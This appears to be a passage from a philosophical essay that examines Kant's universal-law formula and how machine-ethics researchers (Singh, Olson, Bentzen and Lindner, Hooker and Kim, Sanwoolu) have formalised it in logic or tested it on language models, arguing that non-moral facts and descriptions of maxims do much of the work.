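Line 3 is the difficulty because it is a claim about what is good. Kant argues for it at the beginning of the *Groundwork* by appealing to ordinary moral thought. Freyenhagen thinks Hegel would grant it for the sake of argument, but we cannot grant it if we are asking whether universalisability is enough by itself. Line 5 is also doubtful, because a scoundrel has the capacity for a good will without having one. Freyenhagen says this capacity is part of what a good will consists in, not just a condition for having one. But a part need not share the value of the whole. For example, a single word from a fine poem need not share the poem's value.

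Line 1 also causes trouble for Kant's derivation of the universal-law formula, which left the moral law with nothing but its form. Parfit objected that if some ends hold for every rational being regardless of desires, those ends could remain as well. A Kantian can reply that the idea of a will that gives itself the law already contains humanity. But Freyenhagen's reconstruction needs line 3 to get from that idea to humanity as an end.

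## What has to be supplied when the test is written in logic?

Philosophers who discuss the universal-law test in ordinary prose can rely on a premise without noticing it, and their critics may take years to find it. This is less likely with a formal proof, because its author has to write down every fact, definition and rule it uses. Anyone can then remove one to see whether the verdict changes. A few researchers in machine ethics, which tries to give computers some capacity for moral reasoning, have written Kant's test in this form.

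In *Prospects for a Kantian machine*, Powers (2006) asked what a computer would need to apply Kant's formula. Kant's theory attracted him because it produces rules, which a computer can work with. He considered three views of how the formula works, which he called mere consistency, commonsense practical reasoning and coherency.

If the test requires only consistency, the machine deduces from the facts whether an action is allowed and rejects any maxim that leads to a contradiction. But wicked maxims seldom contradict themselves, and *Deontological Machine Ethics* warns that such a test may be vacuous because it forbids only obviously contradictory maxims. One remedy is to add subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules, but these could easily include the moral premises that Hegel thought the test needed.

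Commonsense reasoning uses a nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can make a reasoner withdraw a conclusion. A lender normally expects a borrower to repay, but not after learning that the borrower is a swindler. Coherency treats moral deliberation like belief revision, the study of how to adjust a set of beliefs when a new one conflicts with it. If this means that the machine compares a new maxim with those it already accepts, the verdict will depend on the maxims it started with, and a machine that started with a vicious code might keep it.

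Powers did not work out any of these proposals in detail. Bentzen and Lindner (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, concluded that formalising the universal-law formula was still an open problem.

### Kant's formula as an axiom

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote Kant's formula in about 100 lines of code for Isabelle, a program that can check proofs and search for them. The code builds on an existing deontic logic (a logic of obligation and permission) that can express statements of the form "A is obligatory in context B". The software found a counterexample showing that Kant's formula does not follow from that logic, so Singh added the formula as an axiom and then confirmed that the enlarged set of axioms was consistent.

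Robert Stern asks why it should be *wrong* to act on a maxim that fails a formal test. The need for an axiom is relevant to his question because nothing else in the logic connects a self-defeating plan with a prohibited one.

Singh follows Korsgaard's practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the agent could not achieve his purpose in a world where everyone acted on it. The main definitions are these:

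- A *maxim* consists of circumstances *C*, an act *A* and a goal *G*: "In circumstances *C*, do *A* for *G*."
- An agent *wills* a maxim if, at every possible world where *C* holds, the agent does *A*.
- A maxim is *effective* for an agent if *G* comes about exactly when the agent wills the maxim.
- A maxim is *not universalisable* if it would be ineffective for the agent when everyone willed it.

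The axiom prohibits any well-formed maxim that is not universalisable. Singh added "well-formed" after discovering that the formula was inconsistent without it. The condition is meant to exclude useless maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal.

As printed, the definition of "well-formed" excludes much more than this. It requires that "if *C*, then *A*" be false at *every* world, which happens only if *C* holds and the agent does not do *A* at every world. So the agent never does *A*, and never counts as willing the maxim. There is then no world in which everyone wills the maxim, so it automatically counts as not universalisable, and the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim. Singh does not draw this consequence, and clearly intends only that the circumstances should not guarantee the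 act. Moving one quantifier would correct the definition, but someone would then have to run the proofs again.

### Lies, jokes and murderers

Singh defines a lie as a maxim whose act requires knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal requires somebody to believe it. The proof that lying is wrong also needs a factual input, which Singh calls the convention of trust: if everyone utters a given false statement, nobody will believe it. If everyone wills the liar's maxim, everyone utters the falsehood, so nobody believes it and the liar does not achieve his goal. His maxim is therefore not universalisable, and the axiom prohibits it.

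A joke can also involve a false statement, but its goal does not require anyone to believe the statement. Isabelle accepts a proof that joking is permissible, and the line that completes it does not cite the convention of trust. Similarly, Singh notes that the proof permitting a lie to the murderer at the door does not use its common-sense assumptions, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition.

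The murderer proof shows how much the result depends on which factual assumptions are chosen. Singh replaces the convention of trust with a narrower assumption, that a person disbelieves a statement if he thinks the speaker is lying. Singh also assumes that under a universal law, a person expects others to act on the maxim if he thinks they believe they are in its circumstances. The murderer believes that the householder has not seen through him, so this assumption gives him no reason to expect a lie.

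If we put the convention of trust back, the first proof prohibits the householder's lie. He knowingly says something false, and his goal of protecting his friend requires the murderer to believe it, so his maxim is a lie by Singh's definition. Singh does not make this comparison, but it follows from the two sets of assumptions. Both concern how people form beliefs, and neither includes a claim about right or wrong. We have to decide which set describes people better before we can use the logic to reach a verdict.

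Singh compared the program with the deontic logic on its own and with a formalisation that Moshe Kroy published in 1976. There were eight tests:

1. whether the formula adds anything to the base logic;
2. whether an obligation on one person holds for everyone;
3. whether obligations can never contradict each other;
4. whether a duty to do two things is equivalent to a duty to do each;
5. whether the system prohibits acts that not everyone could perform;
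6. whether it represents maxims as well as acts;
7. whether it can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as false promising;
8. whether it can prohibit natural acts, such as killing.

The base logic failed every test. Kroy's version passed the first two, and Singh's passed all eight.

As Singh describes it, Kroy's version says that an act permissible for one person is permissible for everyone, which is close to Hare's thesis about like cases. It failed to prohibit false promising or killing, which Hare would have expected of such a thesis. Singh's perfect score is weaker evidence than Kroy's score, because Singh developed the program against the same tests. The tests also leave out the hardest cases by not checking whether the program wrongly passes the fanatic or wrongly fails the woman who plays tennis while others are at church.

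### Where the maxim comes from

Singh admits that the program does not solve the problem of tailoring. In Singh's own example, John Doe resolves to lie for money when his name is John Doe, and this maxim passes the formula when it should not. Singh accepts that dismissing the name as morally irrelevant requires a definition of moral relevance, which the program lacks.

Singh's proof about lying does condemn John Doe, but only because the program cannot express what he was trying to do. The program treats circumstances as true or false of a whole world, not of each person in it, and the proof assumes that they hold at every world. If "my name is John Doe" is true everywhere, the universal law makes everybody lie, and trust collapses. If circumstances could vary from person to person, as names do, the law would cover very few people and his maxim would pass.

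To use the program, someone would have to turn a real situation into a maxim. Singh imagines a drone that must decide whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital, and gives it the maxim of bombing a factory next to a hospital, when at war, in order to end the war soon. Whoever writes this maxim has already decided that the hospital is morally relevant and the colour of its roof is not. Singh suggests that future programs might use rules of thumb about moral relevance, or learn from data how to formulate maxims. If people labelled the relevant details in that data, their moral judgments would become an input to the test.

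### Willing an act as a cause

Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL), which appeared in April 2026, also follows the practical reading. Singh's definition of effectiveness requires the goal to come about exactly when the agent wills the maxim. Because this is a correlation, it gives odd results. For example, a man who waters his garden to keep it green has an ineffective maxim if rain would have kept it green anyway. Olson instead adds a way to express that one thing *causes* another, and looks for the contradiction in what the agent wills about causes.

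A maxim in FULL has an act and a purpose but no separate place for circumstances. Olson's version of the borrower is Karli, who makes a false promise to Jan to get money for travel. Her maxim is

*M* = For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli)).

In this logic, "permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" describe whole maxims of this kind, so the same act can get different verdicts when people do it for different purposes.

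The proofs rely on four principles about rational willing. A rational agent does not will both a thing and its opposite. She wills whatever follows from what she wills, given the facts. If she wills a maxim, she wills that the maxim's act be a cause of its purpose. And since only a living agent can will anything, willing anything commits her to being alive.

To universalise a maxim, we replace the agent with everyone who has the same purpose. Karli's maxim becomes the law UL(*M*), that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. This law covers even rich people who want to travel, whereas the law Kant's borrower considers covers only people who believe they are short of money.

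Olson then states the permissibility rule:

Γ ⊢ Perm(*M*) ⇔ Γ, Wills(*a*, UL(*M*)) ∧ Wills(*a*, *M*) ⊬ ⊥

Here Γ is the set of background facts, *a* is the agent, ⊢ means "proves", ⊬ means "does not prove" and ⊥ is a contradiction. In words, a maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows when the agent wills both the maxim and its universal law. Olson adds that a maxim is impermissible by default if nobody can prove it permissible. Despite this apparently cautious default, leaving out a fact can only make the logic more permissive, because the main rule permits a maxim whenever no contradiction follows.

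### Karli's three maxims

To show that the false promise is impermissible, Olson supplies three background facts:

- **B1:** Somebody other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2:** A promise to repay causes the promiser to have travel money only if the other person believes it.
- **B3:** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof runs as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1 somebody else wants travel money, so under this law that person makes a false promise.
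2. By B3, nobody believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, promising does not cause anyone to have travel money. Karli therefore wills that her own false promise not cause her to have it.
4. In willing her maxim, Karli wills that her false promise *does* cause her to have it.
5. She wills a thing and its opposite, so her maxim is impermissible.

This is a contradiction in conception, which in FULL is always a contradiction about whether the act causes the purpose. The proof supports the Kantian reply to Hegel, because it has no premise that promising ought to exist or that lenders have a right to their money.

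Olson's murder case adapts Korsgaard's job-seeker. Karli murders the other candidate to be hired over him and hold the job securely. The background facts are that murder achieves this purpose only if nobody murders Karli, and that somebody else wants to be hired over her and keep the job. Under the universal law, that person murders Karli, so killing the other candidate does not secure her the job.

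Olson concedes that the existence of such a rival is a strong assumption, but defends it on the grounds that Karli can never be certain there is none. B1 in the false-promise proof has the same defence. But a person who cannot rule out a rival may still have none. The argument would justify only a premise about Karli's *risk* of being murdered, and a risk does not contradict her purpose the way a certain murder does.

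In the last case, Karli refuses to help anyone so that she has time for leisure. Olson assumes that every agent wants leisure and that no agent can live without someone else's help. Under the universal law nobody helps Karli, so she wills a world in which she is not alive. But willing anything commits her to being alive. Since the contradiction concerns a condition of all willing rather than the purpose in her maxim, it counts as a contradiction in the will under FULL.

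The premise about being alive causes a problem because the formulas do not mention times. Karli must be alive *when* she wills something, but that does not mean she must will to be alive afterwards. Suppose a mother gives up her life to save her child. She wills an act that she knows will kill her, and willing it commits her to being alive. If the formulas do not distinguish the two times, she contradicts herself before anyone universalises her maxim, and FULL forbids her sacrifice.

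### Three checks on the proofs

Each of the next three derivations applies the rules of FULL by hand to a changed set of facts or a changed maxim. These derivations are not Olson's.

Suppose we delete the background facts B1, B2 and B3 from the false-promise case. Karli still wills that her false promise cause her to have travel money, and that everyone who wants travel money make a false promise. To get a contradiction, we would have to show that she also wills that her promise not cause her to have the money, and we can't show this without the background facts. The two things she wills are compatible, because both could happen in a world where credulous lenders always pay. By the permissibility rule, her false promise is therefore permissible.

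Deleting B3 alone has the same effect, because nothing then connects false promises with disbelief. So does deleting B2 alone, because nothing then connects disbelief with failing to get the money. The form of Karli's maxim therefore settles nothing until someone adds these facts. This does not refute Kant, who never thought we could use the formula to judge a promise without knowing anything about how promises work.

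**Add one actual false promise.** Now suppose that we keep all three facts, and that Karli is honest. She wants to promise Jan that she will repay him, intends to do it, and wants the money for travel. Somewhere else, a man called Bob has made a false promise to repay a loan. We add this fact to the background and reason as before:

1. Since Bob has made a false promise, B3 implies that nobody believes promises to repay, so Jan does not believe Karli's.
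2. By B2, her promise does not cause her to have travel money.
3. What Karli wills includes what follows from the facts, so she wills that her promise not cause her to have the money.
4. In willing her maxim, she wills that it does cause this.
5. Her honest promise is therefore impermissible.

Olson says that the actual and imagined worlds differ only in the universal law, so Bob's promise in the actual world should also exist in the imagined one. The original proof carries B1 from one world to the other in the same way.

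The derivation never uses the universal law. Karli's honest maxim fails because, given B3, her promise will not work. The maxim of a man who dances to bring rain would also fail FULL, since he wills that his dance cause rain when the facts imply that it does not, yet his plan is only foolish and wrongs nobody. A Kantian could avoid this by checking that a maxim is a sensible means to its end before universalising it, and FULL would need a similar step.

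The immediate fault is in B3, under which a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust. In our world, people keep lending money although some borrowers cheat. Olson recognises the problem and cites Powers's point that practices such as promising survive occasional failures. The standard quantifiers "all" and "some" cannot express this, so Olson plans to add others such as "most" and "few".

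That would be an improvement, but it would require other changes. If trust collapses only when most promises are false, the proof can no longer rely on B1, because one other person who wants travel money cannot make most promises false. We would have to know how many people want travel money and what share of all promises theirs would be. John Doe's maxim would then pass, since a few people who share his name cannot destroy trust. His maxim fails under B3 as written only because B3 overstates the damage that one lie does.

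Finally, suppose that Karli murders Jan only because she wants him dead. Her universal law is that whoever wants a person dead murders that person. Olson's two facts about murder concern being hired and keeping the job, so they do not apply to this maxim. Nothing in the stated facts implies that murdering Jan would fail to make him dead, so there is no contradiction and the murder is permissible under the test.

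This is the case of killing from hatred, which Korsgaard conceded was difficult for the practical reading. We could try to derive a contradiction by adding the premises that somebody wants Karli dead and that murdered people are not alive. Under the universal law somebody would then murder Karli, so she would will a world in which she was not alive. But the verdict would depend on whether Karli had an enemy, and the test would permit murder by someone whom nobody wanted dead.

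Even then, the test would produce the wrong kind of duty. The contradiction would concern her being alive rather than whether the murder achieves its purpose, so it would count as a contradiction in the will under FULL. By Olson's definition, such contradictions produce imperfect duties, which require a person to refrain only sometimes and to some extent. Kleingeld answered a similar worry from Herman by arguing that nobody has latitude to act on a maxim that fails the test. The maxim is impermissible under FULL, but FULL's definition of the resulting duty allows that latitude again.

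### Helping others for leisure time

Olson proves that it is impermissible for Karli to help nobody in order to have leisure time, and then derives a positive duty. FULL defines a maxim as obligatory if leaving out its act for the same purpose is impermissible, so it is obligatory for Karli to help somebody in order to have leisure time.

Olson paraphrases this as saying that Karli must help somebody, which leaves out the purpose. But the logic applies obligation to whole maxims, and this maxim includes the purpose of getting leisure time. Helping a neighbour move house is not usually a way of getting more leisure. If we add that helping others does not cause Karli to have leisure time, the maxim of helping for leisure fails in the same way as the rain dance, and Karli has an obligation to act on an impermissible maxim.

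O'Neill's rule for obligations would have blocked this result. She required that the maxim pass the test and that its contrary fail, whereas FULL checks only that the contrary fails. Her rule had its own problems, but adding her first condition to FULL would prevent the logic from requiring what it forbids. Karli would then have no duty to help for the sake of leisure, and Olson would need another way to derive a duty to help.

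The end that supports the duty is also strange. Olson says that an agent who faces a contradiction in the will must adopt the end that the contradiction concerns, which in this proof is Karli's survival. But Kant held that we must make other people's happiness our end, and someone who helps others only to stay alive does not do that.

The duty also depends on how common Karli's purpose is. Suppose she refuses to help anyone so that she has more time for her collection of clockwork trains. The universal law then applies only to people who want time for clockwork trains. Everyone else can still help, so Karli may get the help she needs to live. No contradiction follows, so her refusal is permissible. "Leisure" and "time for my trains" may both honestly describe what she wants, but FULL forbids her refusal only under the first description.

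### Facts, descriptions and moral premises

The table sorts the inputs to Singh's and Olson's proofs.

| Input | Where it appears | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| How false statements or promises affect belief | Singh's lying and murderer cases; Olson's B3 | Factual |
| Getting the money depends on being believed | Olson's B2 | Factual |
| Somebody else wants the money or the job; everyone wants leisure | Olson's three cases | Factual |
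| A murderer cannot keep a job securely if somebody murders her | Olson's murder case | Factual |
| Nobody can live without help | Olson's case of refusing help | Factual |
| The act and the purpose, and in Singh's program the circumstances | Every proof | Description |
| What counts as a lie or a joke | Singh's proofs | Description |
| Including secure possession in the murderer's purpose | Olson's murder case | Description |
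| A maxim that fails when universalised is prohibited | Both systems | Moral |

The last row is the universal-law formula, so using it does not assume anything disputed by a critic who asks only what *else* the test needs. Olson calls the formula Kant's central moral axiom. Singh's counterexample shows that ordinary principles of obligation do not imply it, so it has to be defended by Kant's derivation or by something like Korsgaard's argument about agency.

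Olson's principles of willing are harder to classify. Consistency and taking one's act to be a means are part of the practical reading itself. The claim that only a living agent can will anything is factual. But the proof about helping requires Karli to will a world in which she stays alive. If this means that every rational person must put survival above her other ends, it is a claim about how to live that a mother willing to die for her child could reject, and it would be fair to count it as a moral input.

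Olson claims that FULL can evaluate actions without built-in moral intuition, given enough non-moral background knowledge. This is largely true of the background facts, none of which describes anything as right, good or owed. FULL also doesn't need a list of moral rules such as "do not harm", with exceptions for cases like surgery, as many earlier systems in machine ethics did. Olson compares Karli the murderer, who cuts Jan with a knife to kill him, with Karli the surgeon, who cuts a willing patient to save his life. The surgeon's maxim passes because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon acted on it.

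But that reasoning doesn't depend on the patient's willingness. Cutting an *unwilling* patient may save his life just as well, so this maxim passes too unless we add that patients would start to avoid hospitals. Most people think consent matters, and Olson's description of the patient as willing suggests the same, but the logic gives no reason to mention it.

Olson concedes more generally that FULL takes the maxim as given and depends on someone having described it properly. If we described the murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells, which it also is, FULL might permit it. Olson agrees with Herman and O'Neill that choosing the right description probably still takes moral intuition and judgment, and concludes that FULL reduces the need for such intuition but may not remove it.

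A formal system makes this difficulty worse in one respect, because whoever words the maxim also determines which facts can count against it. Olson's background fact is about *murdering* rival candidates. If the maxim mentions only the destruction of cells, the fact does not apply until someone adds that destroying these cells is murdering Jan.

Moral intuition may also guide the choice of facts. In each of the three cases, Olson first says that the maxim is clearly or intuitively impermissible, then supplies the facts the proof needs. This is a normal way to demonstrate a new logic, but it does not show what the logic would do for a user who did not already know the answer. To find that out, one person could write a stock of facts about promises, killing and help, and another could submit maxims the first had never seen.

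## Do other designs for a Kantian machine supply the missing content?

A man who kills from hatred passes Olson's test unless somebody adds facts about his own enemies, because the logic gives no weight to his victim. Other designs for a Kantian machine give the victim weight, or rely on a language model to do so. They handle some difficult cases better, but they need more input, some of it moral.

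### Who is affected, and who counts

Bentzen and Lindner encoded the Formula of Humanity instead of the universal-law formula, as part of HERA, a software library for robots and other artificial agents. The user lists the actions open to an agent, their consequences and goals, and the people who matter morally. Equations state which consequences follow from which actions. A further list, the *affect relation*, records whom each action or consequence affects, and whether it affects them positively or negatively. The program then applies these definitions:

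- An action treats a person *as an end* if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none of them affects her negatively.
- It treats a person *as a means* if the action, or something it brings about, affects her and causes one of its goals.
- It is *permissible* if it treats as an end everyone whom it treats as a means. In symbols, ∀*p* (Means(*p*) → End(*p*)).

Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy when she sees how pleased Alice is. Alice's pleasure causes Celia's, so Bob treats Alice as a means. His only goal is Celia's happiness, which does nothing for Alice, so he does not treat her as an end. The program forbids the gift, although it harms nobody. If we add Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the program permits it. So the user's description of Bob's goals determines the verdict, even though the flowers and their effects are the same in both cases.

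By these definitions, killing from hatred is impermissible because the killing affects the victim and causes the killer's goal, and that goal does her no good. We don't have to imagine everyone else doing the same. The program also forbids the false promise, because the borrower's goal is to keep Alice's hundred dollars forever, which is bad for her under the affect relation.

But the user writes the affect relation by hand, and it is often unclear what to include. In another of Bentzen and Lindner's examples, Bob kills himself to escape pain. They assume that his death cannot affect him positively, since he will not be there to benefit, and the program therefore forbids the suicide. Someone who thinks that death can be good for a person in unbearable pain would add a positive effect on Bob, and the program would then permit the suicide. Two people could agree about every medical fact and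 still disagree about whether to add this entry.

The relation also has to distinguish losses that count from losses that do not. Suppose a woman takes her stolen bicycle back from the thief. Her goal is to have the bicycle, which leaves him without it. If we record this as bad for him, the program forbids her to take it back, for the same reason that it forbids the borrower to keep Alice's money. The right verdict requires a moral input: we have to leave out the thief's loss, presumably because he had no right to the bicycle.

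The list of people who matter is a more serious problem, because a fanatic could omit his victims from it. The program would then not check how he treats them.

Bentzen and Lindner also leave users to choose between two definitions of "means". In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway tram from five people towards one. By the definition above, this is permissible because the one person's death does not help to save the five. On their broader definition, an action treats anyone affected by its direct consequences as a means, and they point out that pulling the lever is then impermissible.

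By either definition, Bob may let Alice drown, since he is not using her for anything. Bentzen and Lindner therefore add a principle for duties to help, which requires the agent to choose, from the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Bob must then rescue Alice if the alternative is to do nothing. But the affect relation does not record how large a benefit is. If Bob could instead give biscuits to two strangers, he would have to do that and let Alice drown, because it would benefit two people rather than one. We could correct this by ranking needs, as Rawls did with his true human needs, but the ranking would be a further input.

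Bentzen and Lindner could not handle Kant's example of neglected talents. In their version, Bob benefits whether he becomes an artist or lazily enjoys himself, and they found it unclear what, beyond happiness, Kant meant by the advancement of humanity.

Later work has also drawn content from the Formula of Humanity. In *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, Mougan and Brand (2023) proposed a Kantian approach to fairness metrics, which are statistical measures of whether a system treats different groups fairly. They mention both formulas but rely mainly on the Formula of Humanity, which they say provides "the material of the moral law".

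### Plans that interfere with one another

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, tried to derive respect for other people from the idea of acting for reasons. They were responding to a program by Anderson and Anderson that learned its principles from professional ethicists' judgments, which Hooker and Kim thought too unreliable to build on.

They call "*C* ⇒ *A*" an action plan, meaning that the agent takes the conditions *C* as sufficient reason to do *A*. If the conditions justify the act for her, they justify it for anyone else to whom they apply. From this Hooker and Kim derive a *generalisation principle*: it must be rational for the agent to believe that she could carry out her plan even if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. In symbols, the plan of agent *a* is generalisable only if

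◇P(*C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*(*C*(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*)))

where ◇ means "*a* can rationally believe that" and P means "it is physically possible that".

Their example is a man who steals a watch from an open display. His reasons are that he would like a new watch and that he can get away with stealing one. If everyone with those reasons stole a watch, the shop would lock up the watches and install a security system. He could then not get away with stealing one, so his plan is not generalisable. As in the borrower's case, this argument depends on a fact about how people respond, but not on a premise that theft is wrong.

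Hooker and Kim try to prevent tailoring by requiring a plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasons allow. An ambulance driver uses his siren when there is no emergency because he is late for a meeting with his boss. If he would do the same when late to collect his children, his real reason is that he needs to be on time for something important. The narrow plan, which covers only meetings with his boss, would pass because such meetings are rare, but the general one fails because the city would start to monitor its drivers. This requirement relies on O'Neill's question about what the agent would have done in other circumstances, and it removes John Doe's name in the same way. Hooker and Kim leave people to identify these general plans.

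Killing from hatred passes the generalisation principle, since a man can rationally believe that he could kill his enemy in a world where everyone else with an enemy tried to do the same. To condemn him, Hooker and Kim need their *joint autonomy principle*. An agent violates other people's autonomy if she is rationally constrained to believe that her plan interferes with theirs. If only one other person, *b*, is involved, with the plan *D* ⇒ *B*, then *a* violates *b*'s autonomy when

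□P(*C*(*a*) ∧ *D*(*b*)) ∧ □(*A*(*a*) ↪ ¬*B*(*b*))

where □ means "*a* is rationally constrained to believe that" and ↪ ¬ marks interference. In words, *a* has to accept that both sets of conditions could hold together, and that her doing *A* would interfere with *b*'s doing *B*.

Suppose you plan to cross the road to a bus stop when no cars are coming. If I pull you back while the road is clear, I interfere with your plan. If I pull you out of the way of a car you haven't seen, I still stop you from crossing, but I do not interfere with your plan, because you planned to cross only if no car was coming. This explains rather well why most people would be grateful for the second pull and angry about the first.

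The autonomy principle condemns the hater and the fanatic, because killing people interferes with nearly everything they plan to do. Hooker and Kim argue that an agent legislates for everyone, and that a set of rules for everyone is rational only if the rules do not interfere with one another. This asks for more than consistency, because an agent can consistently grant that other people have good reasons for their plans and still try to stop them, just as a chess player can grant that her opponent has good reason to take her queen and still try to protect it. Treating other people's success as a limit on what I may do assumes that their plans have some claim on me, and the fanatic denies that his victims' plans do.

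McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, gives an example that suggests the principle is also too strict. Two guests at a party both plan to eat the last slice of brie, and one reaches the table first. He frustrates the other guest's plan but does nothing wrong.

Hooker and Kim could answer that the slower guest only planned to eat the slice if nobody else took it first, just as you only planned to cross if no car was coming. But the same reply would excuse murder. If a victim plans to go to work tomorrow unless somebody kills her, then killing her doesn't interfere with her plan. We accept the condition about the cheese and reject the condition about murder because we think people have a claim to their lives but not to the last slice. Hooker and Kim consider the idea of interference clear enough for practical purposes and do not analyse it further, so their logic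 gives no other reason for treating the two conditions differently.

Hooker and Kim use their principle of autonomy to correct a moral intuition. In an example from Anderson and Anderson, a patient refuses to take his medicine on time, and a machine must decide whether to tell a supervisor. Ethicists thought that telling the supervisor would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim reply that it would not, because the patient may prefer that the supervisor not know, but a preference is not a plan of action. This result is clear and does not rely on expert opinion. By the same reasoning, though, someone who secretly reads your diary does not violate your autonomy if he doesn't prevent you from doing anything. Most people would conclude that autonomy involves more than carrying out plans, or that we need another principle to protect privacy.

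McDonald also objects that the generalisation principle, like Shafer-Landau's three steps, does not test for a contradiction in the will, so it permits the prosperous man to refuse all help. Hooker and Kim's third principle might require him to help. Under this principle, an agent should choose, from the actions the first two principles allow, one that she can rationally believe produces at least as much utility as any other. They define utility as whatever the agent regards as an end in itself. If utility includes everyone's happiness, the principle has a moral input. But if the prosperous man may decide for himself what counts, he can choose his own comfort and go on refusing.

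Two of McDonald's examples describe actions that are meant to satisfy all three principles and still be wrong. In "Veer", everyone travels in self-driving cars and has agreed that, when a crash seems inevitable, a car may swerve into pedestrians if there are fewer of them than passengers. This example is not decisive, because Hooker and Kim require consent to be informed and given by people with realistic alternatives, and a child on the pavement has probably not consented at all.

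In "Lock", people buy a car on the condition that it will not let them out unless they are about to do whatever benefits the greatest number of people. Adults could understand and freely accept these terms, so Hooker and Kim have a harder time explaining why the car should not keep them inside. McDonald thinks the buyer treats his future self merely as a means, which the Formula of Humanity forbids. But he doubts that a machine could apply this formula, since it takes ethical insight to recognise persons and to distinguish treating someone as a means from treating them merely as a means. Bentzen and Lindner's program avoids that difficulty only because its user lists the persons and says how each action affects them.

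Kim, Hooker and Thomas Donaldson later suggested, in *Taking principles seriously* (2021), that neural networks could supply the facts to which the logic applies its principles. McDonald replied that neural networks were good at recognising patterns, whereas the generalisation principle requires imagining a world in which everyone acts on a plan. Language models can now describe such worlds easily, which weakens that objection. Better engineering does not answer his point about ethical insight, because someone still has to say which judgments about persons are correct.

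### Letting the machine word the maxim

Sanwoolu (2025) proposes that a language model might also word the maxim, which Singh and Olson had to do by hand. The proposal is part of a defence of Kantian ethics as a framework for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. It does not treat the machine as a moral agent, because Kant's moral agents give themselves the law, while a machine follows its programming and training. But a machine could follow the universal-law test without acting from duty, just as a child can follow her parents' rule against lying without understanding the reasons for it.

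Sanwoolu chooses the Formula of Universal Law because Kant's other formulas involve ideas such as humanity and autonomy, which are hard to apply to machines. If the formulas are equivalent, as some interpreters think, the universal-law formula gives the same results without these ideas. This choice is risky because a machine that used only the universal-law formula would lack the principle that protects the fanatic's victims.

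No fixed rule determines how detailed a maxim should be. Sanwoolu adopts an account of practical judgment, partly from Vaccarino Bremner, in which a person starts with a general maxim and revises it when she notices something important about the case. Suppose she has promised Toby $5,000. She starts with the maxim of always keeping promises, then remembers that she made this one under duress. She revises the maxim to allow breaking promises made under duress, and tests the new version.

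Sanwoolu suggests that transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, have a functional equivalent of this judgment. A transformer interprets each word using the words around it, so it can distinguish "lies" in "speak no lies" from "lies" in "he lies down". This sensitivity to context differs from noticing that duress matters, because a dictionary records the two meanings of "lies", whereas the claim that a threat can release someone from a promise is a moral one. A language model can learn that claim only from people who have made it or from examples that reflect it.

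Sanwoolu tried the idea on Gemini, Google's language model, with the sentence "Harry baked bread in an inefficient oven." Asked for Harry's maxim and whether it could be universalised, Gemini first suggested that he was willing to use an inefficient oven even though it wasted energy and resources. It concluded that this maxim failed. Asked for other possible maxims, it offered these:

- using whatever appliances he has, however inefficient, which it said probably fails;
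- using this oven because he cannot afford a better one, which it said might pass or fail depending on the wording and context;
- using it this once while working towards a more sustainable solution, which it said was more likely to pass.

Sanwoolu sees these answers as simulating sensitivity to context, especially where they mention poverty. The answers also reproduce the problem of description, since the verdict on Harry's single act ranges from "fails" to "more likely to pass". The prompt doesn't include what he can afford or intends to do later, so Gemini had to invent these details. The user had also decided, by calling the oven inefficient, that its efficiency was relevant. The last maxim looks tailored to pass, since the borrower could similarly resolve to make one false promise while working towards solvency.

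Gemini's explanation of the first verdict refers to a duty to respect humanity and the environment. Nothing in the form of Harry's maxim supplies such a duty. Sanwoolu acknowledges that Gemini argued from consequences, that nobody had aligned it with Kant's formula, and that its answers drew on sources from the internet. The exchange illustrates the proposal but is not a controlled test of it.

To improve on this, Sanwoolu proposes training a machine on examples of how a Kantian agent acts, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from her behaviour. The machine might observe a doctor avoiding an effective diabetes drug because her patient has another illness, and could learn to include such details in its maxims. But somebody would have to choose which Kantian agent it should imitate. A machine trained on Kant's conduct would learn not to lie even to the murderer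 at the door, while one trained on a person who followed Korsgaard's reading of the universal-law test would learn that it may lie to him.

### What language models have done with universalisation

A language model could plausibly supply many of the facts in Singh's and Olson's proofs, such as how lenders respond to false promises. The best-known experiment on universalisation by language models did not test this, because the researchers supplied the important fact. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), several copies of a model shared a resource, such as a lake of fish, that would run out if they took too much. The researchers added a sentence to each copy's memory saying that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Excluding two cases in which the resource had already lasted the maximum time, the added sentence extended the resource's survival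 by an average of 4 months, raised the total gain by 29 units and improved efficiency by 24%.

These are substantial effects, but the sentence contains both the thought of everyone acting alike and the largest sustainable catch, so comparing runs with and without it cannot show which of the two helped. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), which used the same sentence with five copies of a model, explains that the sentence is meant to help because models may fail to cooperate when they cannot predict the long-term results of their actions. On that explanation, the sentence mainly supplies facts. The question it prompts is also closer to Singer's "What if everyone did that?" than to Kant's.

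Other research uses "universalisability" in a weaker sense. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026), a study of four models, measures it by whether a model applies its values consistently in different contexts. A model that consistently applied fanatical values would therefore score well.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) uses logic to help check a model's consistency. It translates answers about a workplace dilemma into formulas and finds that two of them conflict. One allows that strictly upholding company policy may be the only right thing to do, while the other says that people must always explore alternatives. Logic can expose this conflict, but we need some other reason to decide which answer to give up.

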